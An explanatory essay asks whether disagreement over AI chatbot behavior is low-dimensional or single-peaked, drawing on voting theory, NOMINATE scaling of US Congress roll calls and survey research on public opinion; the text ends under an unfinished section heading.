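# Is disagreement over AI behavior low-dimensional or single-peaked?

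## What low-dimensional and single-peaked mean, and how each is tested

People disagree about how AI systems should behave. If a user asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner, some people want the chatbot to answer, some want it to answer with warnings, and some want it to send the user to a doctor. Anyone who must choose one behavior for many users has to settle disagreements like this, and voting theory offers two ideas about what makes them easy to settle. A disagreement is low-dimensional when people's positions on one or a few underlying scales predict most of their separate opinions. It is single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favorite. A disagreement can have either property without the other, and data that test one can be useless for testing the other.

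### One dispute, three options

The three policies are Answer, Warn and Refer. A preference ranking is one person's ordering of the options from best to worst, without ties, so three policies allow six rankings. An axis is a left-to-right order of the options. The natural axis here runs from least to most cautious: Answer, Warn, Refer.

A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if it has one favorite point and falls steadily on either side of it. If the axis runs from Answer through Warn to Refer, someone whose favorite is Answer must rank Warn above Refer. Someone whose favorite is Warn may rank the other two in either order, since they lie on opposite sides. The definition rules out valleys, where an option ranks below both something to its left and something to its right. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022), a survey of the theory, gives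 the example of a politician who ranks an income tax rate of 20% first, 70% second and 40% third.

That politician would be odd, but a similar preference about chatbots is less so. A pharmacist might rank Answer first, Refer second and Warn last, reasoning that a hedged answer gives the user a dose along with so much boilerplate that the one important caution goes unread. A preference is double-peaked when, as here, an option ranks below the options on both sides of it.

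A group is single-peaked if every member's ranking is single-peaked on the same axis. The axis can be fixed, meaning the analyst specifies it before looking at the rankings, or free, meaning any order of the options is allowed. A free axis makes the claim much weaker. One person always satisfies it, because every ranking is single-peaked on some axis.

Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, argues that single-peakedness is more plausible for numerical choices, such as the size of a budget, than for elections, where the left-right spectrum only approximates what voters care about. By that reasoning, preferences over how many warnings a chatbot should attach seem more likely to be single-peaked than preferences over differently worded replies, since people may care about a reply's tone, length or accuracy as well as its caution.

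### Majority cycles

Take three people with these rankings:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Answer | Warn | Refer |
| Middle | Warn | Refer | Answer |
| Worst | Refer | Answer | Warn |

Different majorities prefer Answer to Warn (Ana and Chloe), Warn to Refer (Ana and Ben), and Refer to Answer (Ben and Chloe). This is a majority cycle, also known as a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Whichever policy the developer adopts, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. If the group votes on two policies at a time and drops the loser, the result depends on the order of the votes. Refer wins if the group starts with Answer against Warn, and Answer wins if it starts with Warn against Refer.

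No axis makes this group single-peaked. With three options, a ranking fails to be single-peaked on an axis exactly when it puts the middle option last. A group ranking three options is therefore single-peaked exactly when there is some option that nobody ranks last, because that option can go in the middle. Here Ana ranks Refer last, Ben ranks Answer last and Chloe ranks Warn last, so no option can go in the middle.

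With more than three options, every set of three must still pass this test, but that is no longer enough. Suppose we add a fourth policy, Ask, under which the chatbot first asks the user about age, dose and other medicines. Ana's full ranking is Answer, Ask, Warn, Refer, and a fourth person, Dev, has the ranking Refer, Ask, Warn, Answer. Two people can't put three different options last, so every set of three passes. But no axis makes both rankings single-peaked. Ana's top two options must be neighbors on the axis, and so must Dev's, so Ask is between Answer and Refer, and Warn is at one end. Warn is then next to either Answer, which is a valley for Dev, or Refer, which is a valley for Ana.

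*On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) builds on a theorem by Ballester and Haeringer, which shows that a set of rankings fails to be single-peaked exactly when it contains at least one of two patterns. In the first, three people disagree about which of three options is worst, each ranking a different one below the other two. In the second, two people rank three options in opposite orders, but both rank a fourth option above the middle one.

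A single-peaked group with an odd number of voters cannot have a majority cycle, but a group without a cycle need not be single-peaked. Suppose a single-peaked group did have a cycle among three options, and call the one in the middle of the axis M. A majority would prefer another option, X, to M, and a majority would prefer the third option, Y, to X. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and that member would rank M last of the three. That ranking has a valley at M, which single-peakedness forbids. The odd number only rules out ties. In an even-sized single-peaked group, ties can prevent a clean collective ranking, but, as Elkind and colleagues note, strict majorities still never form a cycle.

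A cycle therefore refutes single-peakedness on every possible axis. The absence of a cycle establishes very little. Go back to three policies and replace Ben with Dev, who ranks them Refer, Warn, Answer:

| | Ana | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Answer | Refer | Refer |
| Middle | Warn | Answer | Warn |
| Worst | Refer | Warn | Answer |

Refer now beats each of the other two policies by two votes to one, and Answer beats Warn, so there is no cycle. But each policy is still someone's last choice, so the group's preferences are not single-peaked.

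Groups without structure usually have a policy that beats both rivals, even though they are not single-peaked. Lackner and Lackner compare the two properties under the assumption that every possible tally of rankings is equally likely. For 25 voters and three options, their formulas imply that a policy beating both rivals exists about 94% of the time, while the group is single-peaked about 7% of the time. As the group grows, the first figure tends to 15/16 and the second to zero. Several studies have found that cycles are rare in real elections, but given these numbers, that is no reason to think real voters are single-peaked.

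### Dimensions

A dimension, or latent factor, is a scale inferred from data. A person's position on it predicts many of their separate judgments. Suppose a survey asks about medical questions, legal advice, investments and household chemicals. If the people who want caution on one topic mostly want it on the others, a single scale of caution summarizes much of the survey. A person's ideal point is their estimated favorite position on such a scale. A dimension usually concerns the pattern of opinion across many questions, whereas single-peakedness concerns how people rank several answers to one question.

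The usual method for yes-or-no votes, in outline, is to give each person a point on a line and each proposal a cut point. The analyst predicts that people on one side of the cut vote yes and people on the other side vote no, then adjusts all the points to make as few wrong predictions as possible. If few remain, one dimension fits.

Such a fit does not test single-peakedness, because a yes-or-no vote offers only two options and a valley in a ranking requires at least three. In a vote between Answer and Refer, Chloe and Dev both choose Refer, so their votes don't show that Chloe, unlike Dev, ranks the compromise last.

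One might hope that the trouble goes away if people vote on every pair of options. It does not. Put Ana, Chloe and Dev in that order on a line. Ana and Chloe vote for Answer over Warn, and Dev votes the other way, so the cut falls between Chloe and Dev. On Answer against Refer and on Warn against Refer, Ana stands alone, so the cut falls between Ana and Chloe. One dimension predicts all nine votes without a single error, and yet no axis of policies makes these three people single-peaked. (The full set of pairwise votes does let an analyst reconstruct the rankings and apply the three-option test to them. It is the good fit that settles nothing.)

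The example is relabeled from one that Elkind and colleagues use to distinguish single-peaked from single-crossing preferences. Single-peakedness depends on an ordering of the options, while single-crossing depends on an ordering of the voters in which the preference between any two options switches at most once. Neither property implies the other. Of the two, a one-dimensional model of votes resembles single-crossing.

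Two dimensions bring a different difficulty. Suppose people judge medical replies on how much detail the chatbot gives and on how strongly it urges the user to see a doctor, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Put Answer at (10, 0), Warn at (10, 10) and Refer at (0, 10), with detail written first. Everyone has one ideal point and simply prefers whichever policy lies nearer to it:

| | Ideal point | Distance to Answer | Distance to Warn | Distance to Refer |
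|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (8, 3) | 3.6 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Ben | (7, 9) | 9.5 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Chloe | (2, 4) | 8.9 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

These distances reproduce the rankings that formed the cycle. Each person's ranking is reasonable. Chloe, for example, wants short replies with few warnings, so she ranks the long reply full of warnings last. Majority rule still produces a cycle, even though two dimensions describe the group's preferences perfectly.

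A model that ranks options by their distance from each person can reproduce any set of rankings if it has one dimension fewer than the number of options. Two dimensions can therefore fit any group's rankings of three policies, so a perfect fit shows little. A low-dimensional account is informative only when it has few dimensions compared with the number of judgments it explains.

### Why the difference matters for voting

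In a single-peaked group with an odd number of members, the median favorite (the middle one when members' favorites are ordered along the axis) beats every other option in a majority vote. Against an option to its right, the median voter and everyone to the left form a majority, and the same holds in the other direction. Choosing the median favorite also gives nobody a reason to misreport. A voter to the left of the median who exaggerates leftward changes nothing, and one who claims a favorite further right can only move the result further from their true favorite. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits both results to Duncan Black's work of 1948. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if preferences are unrestricted, any voting rule under which three or more options can win either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards a false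 ballot.

These guarantees weaken quickly beyond one dimension. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favorite, but a bare majority may still prefer something else.

### What chance alone produces

With few options, many rankings are single-peaked by chance. In a single-peaked ranking on a fixed axis, last place must go to one of the two end options. With that option removed, next-to-last place must go to one of the two new end options, and so on until only the favorite remains. So with m options, 2^(m-1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked. That is 4 of 6 for three options (67%), 8 of 24 for four (33%) and 16 of 120 for five (13%).

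If a survey finds that two-thirds of its respondents have single-peaked rankings of three chatbot policies, that is the share we would expect from random rankings. The same share with five policies would be strong evidence of structure.

The calculation is different for a whole group, because everyone has to fit the same axis. Suppose n people each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random. Their rankings are single-peaked on some axis exactly when at least one option is never ranked last. The chance that nobody ranks a given option last is (2/3)^n. Adding this chance for all three options double-counts the cases where everyone puts the same option last, so the chance that the group is single-peaked on some axis is 3(2/3)^n - 3(1/3)^n. This matches the exact count by Lackner and Lackner.

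| Number of people | Chance on a fixed axis | Chance on a free axis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 78% |
| 5 | 13% | 38% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 0.004% | 0.012% |

Adding options also makes single-peaked rankings less likely to arise by chance. If five people rank four options at random, their rankings are single-peaked about 5% of the time. With five options, this falls to less than 0.3%. When rankings of three options are single-peaked, that is almost no evidence against chance with a panel of three people, but fairly strong evidence with a panel of 17.

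A group can pass this test without an underlying line organizing its opinions, however. Real people do not pick rankings at random, and a group that mostly agrees will pass for that reason alone. If everyone ranks Warn, Refer, Answer in that order, the group is single-peaked. Lackner and Lackner also examine a model in which each ranking becomes more likely once somebody has chosen it. When the second person has roughly an even chance of copying the first, 25 people ranking five options have at least a 21% chance of being single-peaked, compared with a chance below one in 10^20 if they choose independently. A single-peaked group is therefore better evidence of an underlying line when its members hold many different rankings.

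### Near misses and other measures

One careless ballot can keep a group's rankings from being perfectly single-peaked. Deletion distance allows for such exceptions by counting the smallest number of voters, or of options, that an analyst must remove to make the remaining rankings single-peaked. In the cycle of Ana, Ben and Chloe, removing any one person is enough.

The two kinds of deletion suggest different explanations. If removing a few voters makes the group single-peaked, those voters may have misread the question or judged the matter in an unusual way. If removing an option does so, that option may not belong on the line. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives the examples of a little-known party and of a candidate with different priorities from the rest, whom voters judge by other criteria. Ask may be an option of this kind, since a chatbot that begins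 with a question is neither clearly more nor clearly less cautious than one that adds warnings. Deleting an option is the more drastic repair, because it discards everything people said about that option. Deleting enough options also always works, because any group is single-peaked once only two remain.

When deletion distance is measured on three options, at least two-thirds of any group will fit the best free axis, however much its members disagree. This is because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of the group. If that option is placed in the middle of the axis and the people who rank it last are removed, the remaining rankings are single-peaked. If a paper reports that 70% of people fit on three options, that is close to the lowest share possible.

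Studies of legislatures, voters and AI users rely on five measures, of which only the deletion count tests single-peakedness directly:

- Vote classification: the share of yes-or-no votes that a model with few dimensions predicts correctly, often set against a guess that everyone sides with the majority (APRE makes this comparison).
- Variance explained: the share of the variation in people's answers that the leading dimensions reproduce.
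- Gain in held-out accuracy: the improvement in predicting choices left out of the fitting once a model allows for differences between people.
- Deletion distance: the number of voters or options to remove before a group becomes single-peaked.
- Frequency of cycles: how often majorities form a cycle, which can count against single-peakedness but cannot establish it.

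## Roll-call votes in the United States Congress

The best-known evidence that political disagreement is low-dimensional comes from the United States Congress. Its members have cast recorded yes-or-no votes since 1789 on matters ranging from slavery to train services in Montana, and one left-right scale predicts most of them. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showed this with a method called NOMINATE (nominal three-step estimation). The website Voteview publishes scores from NOMINATE and from a simpler method, optimal classification.

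### From votes to positions

In NOMINATE, each legislator has an ideal point, and each roll-call vote has two points, one for the policy that results if the yeas win and one for the policy if the nays win. A legislator usually votes for the outcome nearer their ideal point. Analysts see only the yeas and nays, so they have to infer the points from those votes.

*NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a legislature of three people and two votes. Legislator A votes yea both times, B votes yea and then nay, and C votes nay both times. Suppose the outcomes of the first vote lie at 0.3 (yea) and 0.7 (nay), and those of the second at -0.3 (yea) and -0.1 (nay). The cut points fall halfway between the outcomes, at 0.5 and -0.2. A must then be to the left of -0.2, C to the right of 0.5, and B between the two cut points. On a two-dimensional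 map, each vote has a cutting line instead of a cut point, with predicted yeas on one side and predicted nays on the other.

Real legislators are less tidy, so NOMINATE adds a random element. In one dimension, and with the constants that Everson and colleagues use, the chance of a yea is

P(yea) = Φ(5[exp(-d_y²/2) - exp(-d_n²/2)])

Here d_y and d_n are the distances from the legislator's ideal point to the yea and nay outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. On the first vote, a legislator at the cut point has a 50% chance of voting yea, and a legislator at 0 has about an 81% chance. If the model is right, most wrong predictions should involve legislators close to the cut point. Poole and Rosenthal (1990) reported this result in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*.

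A computer then looks for the points that make the recorded votes most probable. It adjusts the points for the vote outcomes while holding the legislators' points fixed, then adjusts the legislators' points, then the constants, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stabilize.

Optimal classification counts mistakes instead of using probabilities. In one dimension, it starts with a left-to-right order of the legislators and finds the cut for each vote that leaves the fewest legislators on the wrong side. It then holds the cuts fixed, reorders the legislators to remove more errors, and repeats. Poole published a version for several dimensions in 2000. If the liberal senator Edward Kennedy had voted to put the conservative judge Robert Bork on the Supreme Court, NOMINATE would have treated this as a worse error than the same vote from the more moderate Democrat Sam Nunn, while optimal classification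 would have counted each as one error.

### How well the positions predict votes

Raw accuracy overstates how well any model explains a legislature's votes, because many votes are lopsided. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal, in *X-Politics*, give the example of the Open Housing Act of 1968, which the Senate passed by 71 votes to 20. NOMINATE misclassified three senators, so it was right about 97% of them, but guessing that every senator voted yea would have been right about 78%. The proportional reduction in error corrects for this by measuring the share of the guess's errors that the model eliminates. Here the guess makes 20 errors and the model makes 3, so the reduction is 17/20, or 0.85. The aggregate version, APRE, adds up the errors over all votes before making the same comparison.

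Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* (2015) covers both chambers from the 1st Congress to the 113th. In two dimensions, the method classified 13,814,903 of 15,698,103 choices correctly, or 88.00%. Its APRE was 0.6416, which means it made about 64% fewer errors than always guessing the majority side would have. Guessing that way would have been wrong about 12.0/0.3584 = 33.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the method.

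This fit is also much harder to achieve than the perfect fits to three rankings in the previous section. Poole and Rosenthal fitted an earlier two-dimensional NOMINATE model with 303,882 parameters to more than 10.4 million votes, or about 34 votes per parameter.

Most of the work falls to the first dimension. Over 1789-1985, Poole and Rosenthal found that one dimension classified about 80% of votes correctly and that a second added about 3 percentage points. The average hides a lot of variation:

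| Congress | Correct with one dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd House (1851-52) | 70.2% | Poole and Rosenthal |
| 85th House (1957-58) | 78.0% | Poole and Rosenthal |
| 97th House (1981-82) | 84.1% | Poole and Rosenthal |
| 110th House and Senate (from 2007) | about 93% | McCarty and colleagues |

Voteview's *Current Versus Past DW-NOMINATE Scores* (2015) likewise describes the Congresses just before 2015 as nearly unidimensional, with 90% or more of votes classified correctly. Voteview's more recent figures, in *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026, updated in August 2026), track the distance between the parties' average positions and how far their members overlap. Neither measures fit, although parties that are far apart tend to be easy to predict.

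Koford, a critic of the method, argued in 1989 that one dimension could do this well even if Congress really had several, because a first dimension will have some success on any vote that isn't at right angles to it. Poole and Rosenthal responded by calculating how well one dimension would do if legislators were spread evenly over a disc, so that two dimensions mattered equally, and departed from the two-dimensional model as often as real legislators do. It would classify 69.4% of votes correctly, far short of the actual 80%. They also found that the second dimension by itself averaged 70.8% in the House, compared with 66.7% for guessing that every member voted with the majority.

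Other researchers find more structure. Heckman and Snyder, using a different statistical model, concluded that fully accounting for roll-call votes usually takes at least five dimensions. Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011), in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, repeatedly removed the strongest pattern from the votes and looked for others in what remained. They found one or two dominant dimensions, followed by weaker patterns, often tied to particular issues. The disagreement is mostly over how small a pattern can be and still count. A third dimension raised Poole and Rosenthal's accuracy in the Senate by one percentage point but required 77,479 extra parameters. Poole and Rosenthal left it out, which is reasonable for a summary of Congress, but someone who cares about the issue behind that percentage point might want to include it.

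### Civil rights and the second dimension

One dimension was not enough to describe roll-call voting in the middle of the twentieth century. Many southern Democrats supported their party's economic program but opposed civil rights for Black Americans, while some conservative Republicans did the reverse. Civil rights was therefore a cross-cutting issue that divided members within each party. McCarty and colleagues date this second dimension to 1937-1970. An earlier second dimension, also concerned with race, lasted from about 1829 to 1851.

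The final Senate vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 split almost purely along the second dimension, whereas votes on the minimum wage tended to split along the first. Poole and Rosenthal found that the second dimension substantially improved predictions in at least two issue areas in nearly every House from 1939 to 1970.

After the civil rights laws of 1964, 1965 and 1968, this second dimension faded. Americans still disagreed about race, but according to McCarty and colleagues, the disputes increasingly concerned redistribution through programs such as welfare and subsidized housing, and so lined up with the older left-right division. The old kind of Southern Democrat also disappeared from Congress. An issue that once needed its own dimension can thus later fit the main one.

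Some issues fit neither dimension. By the 1970s and 1980s, votes on agriculture had largely stopped following either one. In some periods, almost no issues fit. In the House of 1851-52, as the Whig party was collapsing, even a four-dimensional model classified only 78% of votes correctly.

### Which votes take place

Roll-call data cover only the questions that reached a vote, and party leaders strongly influence which ones do. If leaders block votes on proposals that would split their own party, the remaining votes will mostly divide the parties from each other. The record can then look one-dimensional even when members' opinions are not.

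Ringenberg (2012), in *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting*, describes a case in which this control failed. During the House debate on President Obama's health care law, 40 Democrats whose votes Speaker Nancy Pelosi needed threatened to block the bill over public money for abortion. Three Democrats proposed different amendments, and Pelosi had to allow a vote on the most restrictive, by Bart Stupak and the Republican Joseph Pitts. It passed with 64 Democratic votes, including those of Dave Obey and Jim Oberstar, two committee chairmen whose scores were to the left of Obama's. With a larger majority, Pelosi might have kept the question off the floor, and the roll-call record would not show this division.

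An issue that comes up for a vote a hundred times also influences the estimated dimension more than one that comes up once or never, as Bonica (2016) points out in *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*. Bonica combined legislators' ratings from a business lobby and an abortion-rights group into one scale, and changing the weights on the two issues shifted the legislators' positions considerably. Kisaalita (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, found that a small subset of votes need not give inconsistent scores, but that certain kinds of votes can change the scores substantially.

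Poole and Rosenthal tested the agenda objection by measuring how evenly each Congress's votes were spread over different policy areas. If a narrow agenda were producing the single dimension, a second dimension should help explain more votes when Congress covers more subjects. They found no significant relationship. The test is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the spread of topics varied little between Congresses. It also measures only the topics of votes, while the objection is about which proposals reach a vote. Leaders can hold dozens of votes on farm policy and still block a farm bill that would divide their members.

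A survey avoids some of this, because researchers can ask everyone the same questions whether or not leaders want a vote on them. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, used surveys of candidates to hold the agenda constant from 1996 to 2008. They studied a related question, the growing distance between the parties, but their approach shows how one could separate opinions from the choice of which issues get a vote.

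### Party pressure

Even when a divisive question reaches the floor, members may vote with their party for reasons that have little to do with the question. In a House of 220 members from one party and 215 from the other, where everybody always votes the party line, predicting that every member votes with the majority would be wrong about 49% of the time. A one-dimensional model would predict every vote correctly, so its APRE would be 1. The model would fit equally well if one party chose its position by coin toss before each vote and the other always took the opposite side.

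Congress has been moving toward this extreme. Party unity votes, in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other, made up 85.3% of roll calls in 2025, according to Roll Call's *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026). The previous record was 74.6%, in 2023. With so much party voting, a one-dimensional model is almost certain to fit very well, and we can learn little from that fit about what the members of a party think when nobody is pressing them.

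Ringenberg looked for signs of this pressure in the angle of each vote's cutting line. If the left-right dimension is the map's horizontal axis, a vertical line means only that dimension matters, and a flatter line means the second matters too. Many of the issue areas tested fitted a single dimension poorly. During the Clinton years, however, party unity appeared to override these differences on procedural votes, while members seemed to return to their own views on the issue when a vote changed the content of a bill. This is roughly what one would expect if parties were compressing several dimensions into one.

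Defenders have a good answer for earlier periods. Poole and Rosenthal note that a typical vote after the Second World War split at least one of the parties. The cutting lines of these votes still ran roughly parallel, so the same members tended to defect on different issues. Strict party discipline can't explain that pattern, because these members were voting against their party. The argument has less force for recent Congresses, which fit a single dimension best.

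Bonica found that campaign contributions to candidates who had never served in Congress predicted their later voting as accurately as the votes they cast in their first two years there. Congressional leaders could not have disciplined these candidates before they became members, but the contributions may still reflect what donors expect the party to demand. They therefore do not settle whether a score measures a politician's convictions.

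### Stable scores

Poole and Rosenthal's most persuasive reply is that members' positions are stable. They fitted a separate one-dimensional model to each of the first 99 Congresses, so that every legislator's position could change from one Congress to the next, and then compared the scores of people who served in more than one. The separate scales were very similar, especially after the Civil War. In another test, they let each legislator drift steadily in one direction over a career. This improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and allowing more complicated movements added almost nothing. McCarty and colleagues cite Senator Robert Byrd, who moved only a short distance in nearly 50 years. Since the Second World War, Congress has changed mainly because new members replaced old ones.

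(Voteview also reports an r-squared of 0.998 between its 2015 House scores and the previous release. That figure measures how little the scores changed when Voteview added another Congress to the data, which is a different kind of stability.)

Members mostly kept their relative positions when the leadership and the subjects of votes changed, which we would not expect if the scores reflected only what leaders put on the agenda. The scores were also useful for forecasting. Poole and Rosenthal showed that the announced positions of the Judiciary Committee's members would have been enough to predict the Senate's vote on Robert Bork. So the dimension reflects more than one session's business. But its stability does not settle whether it comes from ideology or party competition, because a legislator usually keeps the same party and much the same voters for an entire career, and either could keep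 a score stable. Everson and colleagues treat that question as unresolved.

### The votes that the models leave out

NOMINATE and optimal classification skip votes in which the losing side has less than 2.5% of the total. When all 435 House members vote, at least eleven must dissent for the vote to be included. Near-unanimous votes are left out because they make every pair of legislators look more alike and give little information about how they differ.

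The effect of this rule on the fit depends on the measure. If 10,000 votes were added to Voteview's data, each with 400 people voting and 4 dissenting, and the model mispredicted every dissenter's vote, accuracy would rise from 88.0% to about 90.2%, because nearly everyone in those votes sides with the majority. APRE would fall slightly, from 0.642 to about 0.637. Neither change would alter the overall picture.

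The rule does affect what the result means. The models describe only contested votes, so they cannot show how much of Congress's business produces no real disagreement. A legislature that agreed on nine questions out of ten and split by party on the tenth could have the same fit as one that split by party every time.

### The extremes against the middle

A left-right scale has trouble with votes in which left-wing Democrats side with Republicans, even when leaders have not pressed anyone to conform. In 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib were the only Democrats to vote against an emergency spending bill for the border, joining all but three Republicans. NOMINATE treats such votes as conservative. Lewis (2026) explains in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* that the model moved all four toward the Republicans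 to accommodate a handful of votes like this one. Ocasio-Cortez ended up as the 29th most liberal of the 58 first-term Democrats with scores.

Many standard models assume that the chance of a yea vote rises or falls steadily from one end of the scale to the other. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model in *Ends Against the Middle* (2023) drops this assumption and allows members at both ends to vote together against those in between. It fit votes in the 2019-2020 Congress better than standard methods did. Earlier, Poole and Rosenthal gave each vote two cut points, one on either side of the middle, and found little improvement.

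*Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) offers a different explanation: some members cast protest votes against a bill that they prefer to the status quo, perhaps to show that it does not go far enough. In the Congress of 2021-2022, a standard model ranked the six members of the left-wing group known as the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. When the model allowed for protest votes, all six ranked among the seven most liberal. Adding ordinary dimensions instead did not produce the same correction. Fewer than 1 in 500 votes since the late nineteenth century have been protest votes, so they can badly misplace a few members without much effect on the model's overall fit.

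For single-peakedness, the cause of these votes matters more than their number. A left-wing member might vote against a moderate bill that lies between a strong bill and the status quo on an axis. The record shows the nay but not the reason for it. If the vote is a protest, or an attempt to hold out for the strong bill, the member may still rank the moderate bill second, which makes the ranking single-peaked. But if the member sincerely thinks that a weak reform is worse than none, because it would take away the pressure for a better one, the ranking is double-peaked.

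### One comparison per vote

NOMINATE assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each legislator has one favorite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. The good fit is compatible with that assumption but does not test it, since each vote compares only two options. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery explain that when people with single-peaked preferences of the usual kind choose between two options, the chance of a yea rises or falls steadily along the scale; a model without peaks predicts the same pattern.

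More roll calls do not help much, because most concern a new proposal, and Congress seldom has a reason to vote on every pair of options. This also applies to votes on AI bills.

Roll-call votes don't record how members rank all the alternatives, as the abortion amendments show. Lois Capps, a supporter of abortion rights, proposed an amendment that would have removed all mention of abortion from the bill, and Brad Ellsworth proposed a compromise, but only the Stupak-Pitts amendment reached the floor. Two members could both have ranked the Capps amendment first and voted against Stupak-Pitts, even if one ranked Ellsworth's compromise second and the other ranked it last. If the compromise lies between the other two amendments on the axis, only the first member's ranking is single-peaked.

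## Policy opinions of ordinary citizens

The American public's opinions on policy are much less one-dimensional than votes in Congress. Converse made the classic case for this in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) by measuring constraint, the degree to which a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalizing private industries. NOMINATE also relies on constraint. Poole, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (2011) that when constraint is high, one or two of a legislator's positions are enough to predict many others.

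### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse compared 1958 congressional candidates with a national sample of the electorate. Both groups answered questions about four domestic issues (jobs, education, housing and fair employment) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments and isolationism). Converse measured how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

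| Average association | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

A coefficient of 0.53 means that when two candidates disagree with each other on two domestic questions, the one who is more liberal on the first is also more liberal on the second about three times in four. For two members of the public, with a coefficient of 0.23, it is about three times in five. By chance it would be one in two. The public's opinions were less connected within domestic policy than the candidates' opinions were between domestic and foreign policy.

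The public also combined some opinions differently from the candidates. Candidates who wanted federal aid to education tended to favor involvement abroad, as newspaper readers of the time would have expected, but members of the public who wanted such aid were slightly less likely than others to favor involvement abroad. People who wanted more government welfare services were, if anything, more eager than others to cut taxes.

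Congressional leaders did not choose these questions, so their control of the agenda can't explain why the candidates' opinions on different issues were much more closely related than the public's. Party pressure might still explain it, since candidates may repeat the party's position to an interviewer as readily as on the House floor.

### Answers that changed between interviews

Americans who were interviewed several times over four years often gave different answers to the same question. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 were on the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have been by chance. Converse estimated from roll calls that the figure for members of Congress would be about 18 in 20. People's attachment to a party was far more stable than their opinions on any of the issues. Converse treated the unstable answers as evidence against one explanation of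 low constraint, that each person has a coherent outlook but the outlooks differ too much for a common pattern to appear in pooled answers. He reasoned that if this were true, people should at least give the same answers when asked again.

People's answers in the third interview resembled their answers in the first and second equally. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the third set would have been closer to the second. Converse concluded that the public consisted mainly of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one answering more or less at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electrical power. It fitted the other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

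For the typical question, the model implies that only 6 people in 20 have fixed opinions. If the other 14 toss a coin each time, 7 of them will choose the same side twice, which gives the observed total of 13.

But the same pattern would appear if everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions measured it badly, because with random errors in each interview, the second would predict the third no better than the first does. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that such measurement error explained much of the instability. Converse had anticipated this objection, arguing that the questions used the terms of actual political debates, so people who struggled with the survey would struggle with the debates too. That is a fair point about political understanding, but it doesn't show that the people who changed their answers had no opinions.

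### Ideology, issue-specific views and instability

Half a century later, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan estimated how much of the variation in opinion each competing explanation accounts for. They used a survey that the political scientist David Broockman carried out in January 2014 and repeated in late February. It had 13 policy questions, each with concrete options from very liberal to very conservative. Of the 1,137 people in the first round, 513 also took part in the second.

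Their model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = β_j θ_i + ν_ij + ε_ijt

Here θ_i is person i's position on a left-right scale, and β_j is how strongly question j depends on that scale. The term ν_ij is the person's own view of that issue, which the scale can't predict but which stays the same in both rounds. The last term, ε_ijt, is whatever changed between rounds, including careless answers, vague questions and real changes of mind. Two rounds are not enough to separate these causes.

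| | Ideology | Stable issue-specific views | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one dimension | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| Everyone, two dimensions | 24% | about 31% | 45% |
| High political knowledge, one dimension | 23% | about 39% | 38% |
| Low political knowledge, one dimension | 12% | about 37% | 51% |

(The percentages marked "about" are what the other two leave over.)

More than half of the variation was therefore stable, which is more than Converse's account would suggest, but ideology explained only a quarter of the stable part. For example, people had stable opinions on immigration and marijuana, but those opinions were almost unrelated to the rest of their politics. Their answers on unions were neither stable nor ideological. When the same method was applied to a single survey round, ideology explained 55% of the variation among state legislators, compared with 15% among citizens.

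Adding a second dimension considerably raises the share of variation due to ideology, so some of the variation that seems individual in a one-dimensional model is shared. Researchers often separate economic from social issues for this reason, as Treier and Hillygus did in 2009. Even with two dimensions, more of the variation came from views on particular issues than from ideology.

These shares depend on the questions. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the answer options into three (left of current policy, current policy, and right of it), the share due to ideology rose from 14% to 20%. People were more consistent about the direction of change than about how far it should go. The issues were all prominent, and the researchers expected obscure issues to show less ideology and more instability. AI behavior may be closer to an obscure issue, since most people have probably thought less about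 how a chatbot should answer a medical question than about Medicare.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

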